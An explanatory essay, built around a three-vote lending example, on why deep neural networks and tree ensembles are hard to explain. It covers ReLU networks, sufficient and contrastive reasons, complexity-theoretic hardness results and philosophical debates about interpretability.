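# Why it is hard to explain the predictions of deep neural networks and ensemble models

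## How ensembles and neural networks reach a prediction

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to past examples. It takes a list of facts about a case and returns a prediction. A lender's model, for instance, takes facts about an applicant and returns a loan decision, or a score that someone uses to make the decision. Deep neural networks and ensembles both have a reputation for being hard to explain. A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic, and each layer works on the results of the one before. An ensemble combines the outputs of several simpler models, called base models, by a vote or a sum. Someone with access to either kind of model can print every number in it and repeat every step by hand, but may still be unable to give a rejected applicant a short explanation of the decision.

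Each fact about the case is a feature. With n features, a case is a list x = (x₁, …, xₙ), the model is a function f, and f(x) is the prediction. Some models return a numerical score. Others, called classifiers, return one of a fixed set of labels, such as "approve" and "reject". Choosing a cut-off turns a score into a label. Much of the exact work on explanation concerns the simplest setting, in which every feature and the output are either yes or no (1 or 0). Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) use this setting for readability in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* and note that their findings extend to numerical features and to more than two classes.

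### Trees, linear models and votes

A decision tree is a flow chart. It starts with a test on one feature, such as whether the applicant's income is steady. Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the prediction. Each case follows a single path, and that path is a kind of explanation. For example, an application might be rejected because the applicant has no steady income and has missed a payment.

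A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the products to a constant, the bias: z = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. To classify a case, the model checks whether z is above zero. With two yes-or-no features, weights of 1 and 1, and a bias of −1, z is above zero only when both features are 1, so the model computes AND. With a bias of 0, the same weights compute OR, as Jurafsky and Martin (2024) show in *Speech and Language Processing*. Each weight has the same effect in every case. If a steady income has a weight of 2, it adds 2 to the score of a nurse or a roofer, whatever their other features.

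People can read a small decision tree or a sum of a few terms, but not a tree forty levels deep or a sum of 5,000 terms. However, one small tree is usually a mediocre predictor, and the standard remedy is to use many of them.

A random forest trains many trees, each on a random resample of the training data and often with only some of the features, and predicts by majority vote. The randomness makes the trees err in different places, so the majority tends to be right more often than a typical tree. Boosting trains trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs, with a cut-off if the task calls for a class. *OmniTabBench* (2026), a benchmark for tabular data, describes boosting as a way to turn a weak learner into a strong ensemble step by step, and lists XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost as the optimised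 versions that made it a desirable choice for such data.

These methods are still current, and lenders' data come in tables. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared the main kinds of model on practical tabular datasets in *TabArena* and found that boosted trees were still among the strong performers. Neural networks matched them when given more time and combined into ensembles, and ensembles that mixed different kinds of model did best. A lender who wants the highest accuracy from a table of past applicants is therefore likely to end up with an ensemble, whether they start with trees or neural networks.

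Suppose a lender uses three trees with a single test each. Tree A votes to approve if the applicant has a steady income, tree B if there are no missed payments, and tree C if the credit history is long. The lender approves the loan if at least two trees vote yes. We can write an applicant as (A, B, C), where 1 means that tree votes yes and 0 means it votes no. Someone with a steady income, no missed payments and a short credit history is (1,1,0), so the lender approves the loan.

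Every step is visible, but the steps form three separate paths, one of which leads to a vote against approval. Tree A's path explains only tree A's vote, which would have lost on its own. No single tree produced the approval. It came from combining the votes, and none of the paths shows that combination. Bassan and colleagues start from the same contrast between a single tree, whose decision path one can trace, and an ensemble, for which nothing so direct is available.

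Merging the three trees into one recovers a path. The merged tree tests A, then B, and tests C only if the first two disagree, so it has six leaves. But this method does not scale. With 21 one-test trees on 21 different features and a majority vote, an applicant with exactly eleven yeses is approved. The merged tree must test all eleven of those features before approving the applicant, because any one it skipped might have been a no. Two applicants with different sets of eleven yeses therefore cannot share a leaf. There are 352,716 ways to choose eleven features out of 21, so the tree needs at least that many leaves for approvals. By the same argument, it needs at least as many for rejections, which makes at least 705,432 leaves in total.

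A majority of equal votes has a short description (any eleven yeses are enough), but trained forests rarely have one. Their trees are several levels deep and test the same features at different cut-offs and in different orders. A forest of 500 trees, each ten tests deep, runs 5,000 tests on a single applicant. A full record of those tests is accurate but almost useless for explaining why the forest made its prediction.

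### Layers

A neural network arranges its simple parts in sequence, whereas an ensemble puts them side by side. Each unit in the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, as a linear model does, and then applies a fixed non-linear function to the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units that work in parallel on the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. A three-layer network is therefore f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))). This nesting is called composition, and the number of nested functions is the network's depth, hence the term "deep" learning. The layers before the last are called "hidden" because the training examples specify outputs only for the final layer.

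A linear function of a linear function is also linear, so without the ReLU a hundred layers would reduce to one weighted sum. The ReLU makes the network's function piecewise linear, according to Poole and Mackworth's textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks*. The network uses different weighted sums in different regions of the inputs, so a feature no longer has a single weight that applies to every input.

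The classic small example is a network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which means it outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is true. The features are again called A and B, but here they have nothing to do with lending. No linear model can compute XOR, a result that Jurafsky and Martin trace to a 1969 proof by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. As B goes from 0 to 1, the output has to rise if A is 0 and fall if A is 1, and a linear model cannot do both because its weight for B is fixed. When Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville fit a linear model to the four cases in their textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, the best fit sets both weights to zero and outputs 0.5 every time.

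Two layers are enough. The same chapter gives this solution:

ReLU(A + B) − 2·ReLU(A + B − 1)

The two hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(A + B) and h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1). The four possible inputs give the following results.

| A | B | A + B | A + B − 1 | h₁ | h₂ | Output h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

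In the first row the ReLU turns −1 into 0, which is the only non-linear step the network uses. The mechanism is easy to describe: h₁ counts how many features are true, h₂ is above zero only when both are, and the output is h₁ minus twice h₂.

A's contribution to the output depends on B. Switching A on changes the output from 0 to 1 when B is 0, but from 1 to 0 when B is 1, even though the weights on A are the same in both cases. This is an interaction (a joint effect that is not the sum of separate ones), and no table with one fixed number per feature can express it. The inputs in the middle rows, (0,1) and (1,0), also produce identical hidden values, so someone who inspected only the second layer could learn that exactly one feature was true, but not which one.

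People can understand this network because its weights were chosen by hand. Training instead uses gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction reduces the error. *Deep Feedforward Networks* notes that gradient descent would usually not find clean whole-number solutions like this one, and that the solution it reaches depends on the starting weights.

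*Feedforward Neural Networks* gives a nice demonstration with three yes-or-no features and the rule "if x then y else z". By hand, two hidden units do the job: ReLU(x + y − 1), which is positive only when x and y are both true, and ReLU(z − x), which is positive only when z is true and x is false. The output is a yes if either is positive. Training a network of the same shape on the eight possible cases, for 10,000 passes, produced this instead:

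h₁ = ReLU(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74)

h₂ = ReLU(3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z − 3.84)

output = sigmoid(−4.42h₁ + 6.64h₂ + 4.95)

The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the trained network is within 1 per cent of the right answer on all eight cases. With some effort, one can work out how it does this. The constant 4.95 makes "yes" the default. The first hidden unit is clearly positive unless x is false and z is true, and it cancels the default. The second is large only when x and y are both true, and it restores the "yes". The logic is correct, but half of it is the reverse of what a person would design, and another training run could produce quite different weights. The textbook calls even this small network difficult to explain, and adds that realistic problems have too many parameters to attempt it. Researchers do attempt it, with partial success, but the networks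 are far larger. The chapter's next example, which is still tiny by current standards, recognises handwritten digits with 97.0 per cent accuracy on new images. It has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 512 units and 10 outputs, which gives it 407,050 weights and biases.

### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why a lender approved a particular applicant, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs, such as how the lender decides in general. For the three-vote lender, the global explanation is the easier one, because the lender approves anyone who gets at least two of the three votes. Nobody can hold the global behaviour of a 500-tree forest in mind, so a local explanation seems a more modest request, and it is also what a rejected borrower usually wants.

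Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models are interpretable by construction, such as a table that awards points for each answer and approves applicants above a certain total. People can read the table in the same form in which it computes. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure, applied after training to a model that nobody designed to be read. Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features, are a popular example. Because the procedure is separate from the model, its output can misdescribe the model. This risk does not arise when people read the model itself.

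Bassan and colleagues work on local, post-hoc explanation. Following earlier work by Pablo Barceló and co-authors, they call a model "interpretable" if a computer can generate explanations of its decisions efficiently. This definition is narrower than the everyday one and leaves aside whether people would find the explanations enlightening. That is a real loss, but the definition is exact enough to prove theorems about. Stating those theorems requires some terms from the theory of computation.

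### What "hard to compute" means

If a model's features are all yes-or-no, any question about the model can be answered by running it on every possible input. The three-vote lender has eight possible applicants. Thirty features give just over a billion possible inputs, and with sixty, checking them all would take about 36 years at a billion predictions a second. The important question is whether a faster method can find the answer without checking every input.

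Complexity theory sorts questions by how the work of answering them grows with the size of the input, which here means the model and the case to explain. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some method can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. For example, if the number of steps grows as the square of the input's size, doubling the input quadruples the steps. The work grows far faster with brute force, because each additional feature doubles the list of possibilities to check. Four other classes matter for explanation, and each corresponds to a recognisable kind of question.

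| Class | Kind of question | Example for the three-vote lender | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Work it out directly | Does the lender approve (1,1,0)? | Yes |
| NP | Find one | Does the lender approve anyone without a steady income? | Yes, (0,1,1) |
| coNP | Check all | Does the lender approve everyone with a steady income? | No, (1,0,0) fails |
| Σ₂ᴾ | Find one that survives all | Is there one feature that secures approval whatever the other two are? | No |
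| #P | Count | How many of the eight possible applicants does the lender approve? | Four |

For a problem in NP, a "yes" answer comes with evidence that can be checked quickly. In the lender's case, the evidence is an applicant, and checking it means running the model once. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, compare this to a Sudoku, which can be hard to fill in but takes seconds to check. For a problem in coNP, a single counterexample is enough to quickly verify a "no", but confirming a "yes" may require checking every applicant.

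A Σ₂ᴾ problem combines an NP question with a coNP question by asking whether there is a candidate that passes a check of every case. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) note in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* that a "yes" answer still has a proof, but checking it may take more than polynomial time. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, since a count above zero means that one does. According to Bassan and colleagues, most theorists believe that NP and coNP are strictly contained in Σ₂ᴾ and that #P is harder still.

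One kind of explanation, a sufficient reason, is a set of features that fixes the prediction. Verifying it involves checking every combination of values the other features could take. A contrastive reason is a set of features whose change can alter the prediction, so verifying it involves finding just one case where changing them gives a different result.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. "Σ₂ᴾ-hard" and "#P-hard" are defined the same way for the classes Σ₂ᴾ and #P. These hardness results rule out a fast general method only if P and NP differ, which nobody has proved. At the end of November 2026, Basu and Sabin reported that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ, and that even a proof that they are equal would not necessarily provide a method fast enough to use.

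Complexity theory is changing quickly, though. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) described proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI, both released on 23 November, of an algebraic analogue of the conjecture that P and NP differ. He put his confidence in the original conjecture at 96 per cent. The two companies had also recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture that a standard NP-complete problem needs exponential time. So it is safer to read "hard" as "experts believe that no polynomial-time method exists" than as "takes exponential time". A method whose running time falls well between polynomial and exponential could still be too slow to use on a large model.

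All these grades describe worst cases. If a question about forests is NP-hard, then (assuming P and NP differ) no method answers it quickly for every forest and every applicant. Many individual forests may still be easy. The three-vote lender is easy, and so is a forest of any size whose trees all test the same single feature. Banks train their forests on loan records and don't design them to make such questions hard, so good software may answer the questions in seconds for many of these forests. Running the software on a given bank's model shows whether it is that fast there.

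## What counts as the reason for a prediction

Even for the three-vote lender, "Why did the lender refuse this applicant?" can mean at least four different questions, and a correct answer to one may not help with another.

### Four questions about one refusal

An applicant has a steady income, one missed payment and a short credit history, which is (1,0,0) in the notation used earlier. Trees B and C vote no, and the lender refuses the loan.

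A loan applicant who was refused may want to know which parts of her application determined the result. Her missed payment and short credit history together did, because the lender refuses anyone with both, so her income made no difference.

An engineer is more likely to ask what mechanism produced the result. Three trees voted, and only one voted yes, but approval requires two. The merged tree gives the same results without a vote. The applicant's path through it tests all three features, including her income, even though her income did not affect the result. An accurate record of a mechanism can therefore include facts that did not matter.

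Neither answer explains why the lender's model counts a short credit history against people, which depends on the training data. Suppose the lender used to sell first-time borrowers a loan whose interest rate jumped after six months. Many of them defaulted, so short histories were associated with default in the lender's records, and training produced a test for them. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "why" meaning "how come?" and "why" meaning "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, while ball bearings are round because someone designed them that way for a purpose. The two-vote threshold has a "what for" answer if someone at the lender chose it to limit losses, but the test on credit history has only a "how come" answer.

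One can also ask whether facts about the world justify the prediction. Suppose the lender has withdrawn the bad loan, and the missed payment on the applicant's file belongs to someone else with the same name. She is then a good risk and the refusal is a mistake, but the answers about her file, the mechanism and the training are all still correct. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says that "explanation" here refers to how a model works rather than how the world works, and calls the term misleading.

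*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Presumably the asthma patients in the data had survived more often because they received more aggressive treatment. The lower risk was a reasonable prediction for patients who would get that treatment. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed it, asthma patients might have received less of the care that was keeping them alive.

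The division into four questions is one of convenience, and other authors divide the subject differently. *Position* (2026), which argues that explainable AI is causal inference in disguise, uses six questions. By its standard, an answer is accurate and complete only if it matches the true causal model of the process that generated the data. The question also depends on who is asking. *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022), a review of the philosophical literature, reports Carlos Zednik's view that a model's creators typically ask how it turns inputs into outputs, while people subject to its decisions are more likely to ask why.

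Explaining a decision also differs from justifying it when a human decides. Miller defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) separates the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a conclusion) from the context of justification (the reasons that support it). He argues that technical explanations often give borrowers the equivalent of a judge's report on which neurons fired, which nobody expects from a judge. He wants borrowers to get the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual terms, and an argument that connects them.

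*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) uses "justification" more widely, for whether it is defensible to use a model on a whole population, and separates this from contesting a single decision. A lender may be justified in this wider sense in using a model that is right 19 times out of 20, even though the refusal based on a stranger's missed payment is unjustified.

### Several properties called interpretability

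Lipton finds that "interpretable" covers several properties, though people often use the word as if it meant only one. A model is simulatable if a person, given the inputs and parameters, can work through every step of a prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency means understanding the training procedure well enough to prove, for instance, that it will settle on a unique solution.

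The models described earlier have these properties in different combinations. Anyone with a calculator can simulate the trained two-unit network for "if x then y else z", but its weights have no obvious meaning and depend on the training run. A linear model with 5,000 terms is too long to simulate, but each weight has a clear role and training can reach a provably unique solution. A 500-tree forest is decomposable because each test is readable, but it is not simulatable.

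Readers can misinterpret a model even when they can read its parts. In a linear model of flu risk, Lipton notes, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. He therefore rejects the blanket claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. To match a network's accuracy, a linear model often needs heavily engineered features that mean little to a reader. People have none of the three properties. They explain their decisions post hoc, through a process that may be separate from the one that produced the decision.

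Being able to simulate a model or take it apart helps explain how it computes a prediction, and algorithmic transparency helps explain how training produced the model. A model with all three properties could still reject people it should accept.

Factors other than the model's form can also keep an applicant from learning the reason for a prediction. Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine Thinks*, distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, lack of technical expertise, and the nature of machine-learning algorithms at the scale that makes them useful. Each source needs a different remedy. If the three-vote lender keeps its rule secret, publishing it would be enough, since anyone can understand it. If a lender publishes the weights of a short linear model, some applicants will need help from someone familiar with such models. For a 500-tree forest, even publication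 and expert help may not be enough. Beisbart and Räz describe two obstacles of this third kind in deep networks. The computations are too numerous for a person to follow in reasonable time, and scientists cannot easily match the activity of the units to features they recognise in the data.

### What people expect from an explanation

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences because, in his view, AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. One of his main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, which he calls the foil, but they often don't state the foil. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

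The refused applicant can also get two true answers about the same refusal by the same model, depending on the foil. Suppose the lender approved her last year, when she had a steady income, a short history and no missed payments, or (1,1,0). If she asks why it refused her this time, the answer is the missed payment. Now suppose the lender approved her neighbour, who also has a steady income and a missed payment but has a long credit history, or (1,0,1). If she asks why it approved him and refused her, the answer is her short history.

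If she asks only why the lender refused her instead of approving her, neither answer is better than the other, because changing either entry would have secured the loan. Miller cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument (not the Lipton mentioned above) that a question of this form, "why P rather than not P?", amounts to asking for all the causes of P. Some philosophers also deny that every "why" question has an implied foil. Erik Weber and Jeroen Van Bouwel hold that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, and that a good answer must then show an unbroken causal chain.

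Explanations are also selective. According to Miller, people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a possibly infinite number, and cognitive biases influence their choice. He also reports that citing probabilities is less effective than citing causes. This is a problem for lenders, because a model trained on past loans contains correlations with default. It can show which entry led to a vote against a loan without showing what causes borrowers to default.

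People neither want nor can use a complete account of a large model's prediction. Miller argues that showing someone a causal chain is not the same as explaining, and that most users could not interpret the chain anyway. But shorter accounts can be inaccurate. Beisbart and Räz write that explanations of deep networks seem to be either too complicated or false. An entirely correct explanation would duplicate the model, a point they take from Rudin, and a simplified one gets something wrong. They suggest requiring explanations to be true but allowing understanding to rest on simplified models, provided people know where the simplifications fail. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli grants that explainable AI has put intelligibility ahead of completeness, and even of realism, and argues that this is broadly right. Sarkar expects explanation to become harder, perhaps intractably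 so, as models grow, but thinks that even an incorrect explanation can be useful.

The conflict between keeping an explanation short and keeping it accurate seems less severe when the explanation only has to cover why the model made one prediction instead of a specific alternative, called the foil. For example, if a lender's model approved an applicant last year but rejects them this year, "Your missed payment is what changed since last year" can be true even though it leaves out almost everything about the model.

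Whoever explains a prediction has to choose what to leave out, and can choose in their own interest. Miller observes that a designer who wants users to trust a system might prefer a convincing explanation to one that is more likely to be correct. Lipton notes that when admissions officials attributed their decisions to "leadership" or "originality", these reasons often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Asking recipients whether an explanation satisfies them will not reveal that it is self-serving. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) defines a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, and calls finding one an ill-defined problem because the fit depends on the recipient, the goal and the circumstances. It adds that even when these are fixed, a single prediction can have several satisfactory explanations.

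### Whether interpretability is needed at all

If the word covers so much, perhaps people should stop asking for it. The philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, comes close to this position. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. "Interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms.
2. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can judge whether a technical property of a model correctly defines it.
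3. Where people complain about a black box, they often want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination.
4. They can pursue those ends in ways that involve no interpretation of the algorithm.

She concludes that people who focus on interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem, and that discussion should turn where possible to the goals interpretability is meant to serve. She does not claim to have a decisive case for abandoning the concept, according to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper.

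The complaint about vagueness is fair. Pedeferri notes that an "understandable" algorithm might let people understand the prediction, the inner workings, or the justification. But precise terms can replace vague ones. "Simulatable" is reasonably clear, and the computational definition that Bassan and colleagues use is exact. Krishnan could answer that nobody can show that these define interpretability, but that matters little to someone who only wants to know whether a model has one of these properties.

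Her claim about other means is strongest for reliability. A lender can test a model on loans kept out of training and compare refusal rates between groups without examining the model's weights. Lipton similarly argues that if trust is only confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model needs no interpretation. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes the same approach to medicine. He regards opacity as a problem to the extent that it may stop a model from working on new patients or stop clinicians from using it well.

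However, ordinary tests can miss errors that inspecting the model would reveal. Lipton explains that if the only orange objects in a dataset are basketballs, a classifier might label everything orange a basketball and still be highly accurate on held-out images. A photograph of a pumpkin would expose the error, but someone has to suspect the colour before thinking of that test. Looking at what the model responds to is one way to form that suspicion. Beisbart and Räz call Krishnan's conclusion "too quick" partly because interpretability may be useful for many purposes, as money is. People have good reason to earn money even though they can list everything they want to buy without mentioning it.

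Krishnan's view is harder to defend when people need to be given reasons. Suppose a lender has a model that is always right about who will repay but returns only "repay" or "default". The lender could not have better evidence for its refusals, and its engineers have no errors to fix. But a refused applicant learns only that she would default. She cannot tell whether to pay off a card, wait a year or give up, and testing the model's accuracy will not help her, because it is already perfect. Perfect accuracy also does not show that the model's grounds are acceptable, since it could be right about her because it infers an illness from her spending.

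She might resubmit the form with one answer changed and see whether the output flips. This would tell her something about what determined the output, so it would be an explanation, but only of the model. The model is always right about real people with true records, but the altered form doesn't describe a real person, so the new output doesn't tell her whether changing that part of her life would enable her to repay.

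Krishnan can accept much of this, since she counts justification among the ends worth pursuing. Beisbart and Räz agree that people affected by a decision mainly want the reasons that justify it, but add that stating those reasons requires some explanation of the decision, though not a full account of how the model works. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone owes the applicant even this limited explanation. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people need explanations to protect their interest in "informed self-advocacy", which includes being able to put their case to decision-makers. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, no such right exists.

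A lender could not learn from its own loan records that it had a model like this, because those records show only who repaid among the people who got loans. To find out whether the people it refused would have defaulted, the lender would have to lend to some of them anyway.

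## Reasons that guarantee or overturn a prediction

Someone who asks which entries on a loan form determined the decision may want to know which ones guaranteed it (a sufficient reason) or which ones could overturn it if changed (a contrastive reason).

To define both exactly, take a case x and a set S of features. Hold the features in S at the values they have in x, and let all the others take any values. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call each input that results a completion. S is a sufficient reason if every completion gets the same prediction as x. For a contrastive reason, the features outside S stay as they are, and at least one way of changing the features inside S must alter the prediction. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, state conditions that amount to this:

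S is sufficient if f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every input z.

S is contrastive if f(z on S, x elsewhere) ≠ f(x) for some input z.

A set of features S is contrastive exactly when the features outside S are not sufficient by themselves. Every sufficient reason therefore shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason. Otherwise, changing only the contrastive features could overturn the prediction while the features that guarantee it stayed fixed.

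The full set of features is always a sufficient reason, because it leaves nothing free to vary, but it explains nothing. Researchers therefore look for small reasons, which can be subset-minimal, meaning that no part of the reason is sufficient by itself, or smallest, meaning that no other sufficient reason has fewer features. Suppose a lender approves everyone who has a guarantor, and everyone who has both a steady income and no missed payments. For an applicant with all three, the guarantor is the smallest sufficient reason. The income and payment record together are subset-minimal, since neither is enough alone, but they are not smallest.

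The three-vote lender approves the applicant (1,1,0), who has a steady income (A = 1), no missed payments (B = 1) and a short credit history (C = 0). The table shows how many completions the lender approves for each set of features held at the applicant's values.

| Features held | Completions | Approved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| A | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| B | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| C | 4 | 1 | 25% |
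| A, B | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| A, C | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| B, C | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Only {A, B} and the full set guarantee approval, so {A, B} is the only subset-minimal sufficient reason. The same table also gives the contrastive reasons. With B and C held fixed, one completion is a refusal, so changing A alone overturns the approval, as does changing B alone. Changing C alone does not change the decision, because A and B still guarantee approval.

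An applicant with three yeses, (1,1,1), has three smallest sufficient reasons, because any two of the yeses guarantee approval. The lender could truthfully say it approved her for her income and payment record, or for her credit history and payment record. With 21 equal votes, all of them yes, there are 352,716 smallest sufficient reasons, one for each choice of eleven yeses, and the definition gives no basis for choosing among them.

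A counterfactual explanation specifies which features to change, as a contrastive reason does, but also gives their new values, such as "an income £2,000 higher". Artelt and colleagues define a counterfactual as the smallest change that produces the desired output, for some chosen measure of size. If size is the number of features changed, the smallest counterfactual changes exactly the features in a smallest contrastive reason.

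### Trees, linear models and networks

Barceló and colleagues studied how hard it is to find such reasons for single models with binary features. They phrased each search as a yes-or-no question, such as "Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features?", and proved the following.

| Task | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a given sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
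| Find a smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Find a smallest contrastive reason | P | P | NP-complete |
| Count the approved completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Linear models are easy to search because each feature has its own worst value, whatever the others are. Suppose a score adds 3 for a steady income, subtracts 4 for a missed payment, adds 1 for a long history, and has a bias of −2. An applicant with a steady income, a clean record and a long history scores 2, and the lender approves any score above zero. Losing the income would cost her 3 points, a missed payment 4, and a short history 1. Ranking the features by these losses answers both questions:

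- Holding only the clean record, the worst completion scores −2. Holding the clean record and the income, the worst completion scores 1, so these two are the smallest sufficient reason.
- Changing only the top-ranked feature, the clean record, brings the score to −2, so that feature alone is a smallest contrastive reason.

With a decision tree, one can check a proposed sufficient reason by walking down from the root, following the applicant's branch at each test on a held feature and both branches at each test on a free feature. The reason holds if every leaf reached has the same prediction. One can also easily find a smallest contrastive reason by counting how many of the applicant's answers would have to change to reach each leaf with the opposite prediction, then choosing the leaf with the lowest count.

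Finding a smallest sufficient reason for a tree's prediction is surprisingly hard. Barceló and colleagues prove this with a tree that works like a lender asking for documents in a fixed order. If a document is missing, the lender still approves the loan as long as the applicant has one of its accepted substitutes, all of which come later in the order. For an applicant with every document, a set of documents guarantees approval only if each document outside the set has a substitute inside it. Finding the smallest such set is the dominating-set problem, which is NP-complete, so a fast method for finding smallest sufficient reasons for trees would also solve that problem quickly.

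A subset-minimal sufficient reason for a tree is much easier to find. In *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) describe the standard method, which starts with all the features and drops each in turn if the remaining ones are still sufficient. This takes at most one check per feature, but the result depends on the order. For (1,1,1), trying to drop A first gives {B, C}, while trying to drop C first gives {A, B}.

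In the table, smallest sufficient reasons are easier to find for linear models, but counting is easier for trees, so neither is easier in every case. The comparison also makes trees look easier than they are, because it measures the work relative to the size of the model. Going through the merged tree for a 21-vote majority is fast relative to its size, but that tree has at least 705,432 leaves, while a linear model computes the same majority with 21 weights.

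### Why composition makes reasons hard to check

Neural networks are harder than both because people can build a network for any logical formula. Barceló and colleagues do this with ReLU units. For inputs of 0 or 1:

- NOT x is ReLU(1 − x).
- x AND y is ReLU(x + y − 1).
- x OR y is NOT (NOT x AND NOT y), which chains the units above.

Each unit outputs 0 or 1, so its output can be the input to another unit. Connecting units this way turns a formula with a thousand connectives into a network of roughly proportional size, in which each connective takes the results of earlier ones as input.

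When an input makes the formula false, the empty set is a sufficient reason for such a network's prediction only if the network outputs 0 on every input, which means the formula is never true. Proving that a formula is never true is a standard coNP-complete problem, and every known method may need an enormous search. The shortcuts for the other models fail here because the worst value of a free feature depends on the other features, and there is no list of leaves to check. Finding a smallest sufficient reason adds a search over sets to this check, which puts the problem in Σ₂ᴾ.

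Similar reasoning shows that finding a smallest contrastive reason is also hard. Suppose every corridor in a museum needs a guard in at least one of the two rooms it connects. We can write this as a formula that joins the statements "room u or room v has a guard" for all corridors with AND. A network that computes this formula outputs 0 when there are no guards. The smallest set of inputs that turns the output to 1 is then the smallest set of rooms that covers every corridor. This is the vertex cover problem, which is also NP-complete.

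All these results already hold for networks with a few layers, so the table above does not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Using a finer measure of difficulty, Barceló and colleagues show that smallest contrastive reasons are strictly easier to find for networks of 6 layers than for networks of 36. This result requires that the weights have few digits and that an assumption about the finer classes holds, which looks standard but is unproven.

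### Whether the worst case matters

These results also describe the worst case, which may not reflect how hard it is to explain models trained for practical tasks such as assessing loans. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that a better analysis would identify what makes models hard to interpret in practice.

The objection is fairly strong when applied to contrastive reasons. Software that searches by gradient or by trial and error often finds a change that flips a prediction, and running the model once proves that the change works. But Artelt and colleagues point out that the software usually cannot show that no smaller change exists. For example, an applicant might be told to clear two debts when clearing one would have been enough.

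Looking only for short explanations may make the problem easier, and people only want short ones anyway. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) study this in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* using parameterized complexity, which measures how the work grows with the size of the explanation (or some other limited quantity) separately from the size of the model. Trying every set of five features out of 1,000 takes about 8 trillion checks, while a method that took 2⁵ × 1,000 steps would need only 32,000. They find methods of this faster kind for some restricted models, but not for every short explanation. For a plain set of if-then rules, there is probably no such method for finding a short contrastive reason.

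Finding sufficient reasons for a network's predictions requires a stronger tool than running the model, which tests only one completion at a time. Engineers use network verifiers to prove that no permitted change to an input alters the output. According to *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), a verifier can check a proposed sufficient reason directly, and repeating the check with one feature fewer each time leads to a subset-minimal reason. Verifiers avoid testing completions one by one, but De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) note in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that each of the many calls can still take exponential time in the worst case.

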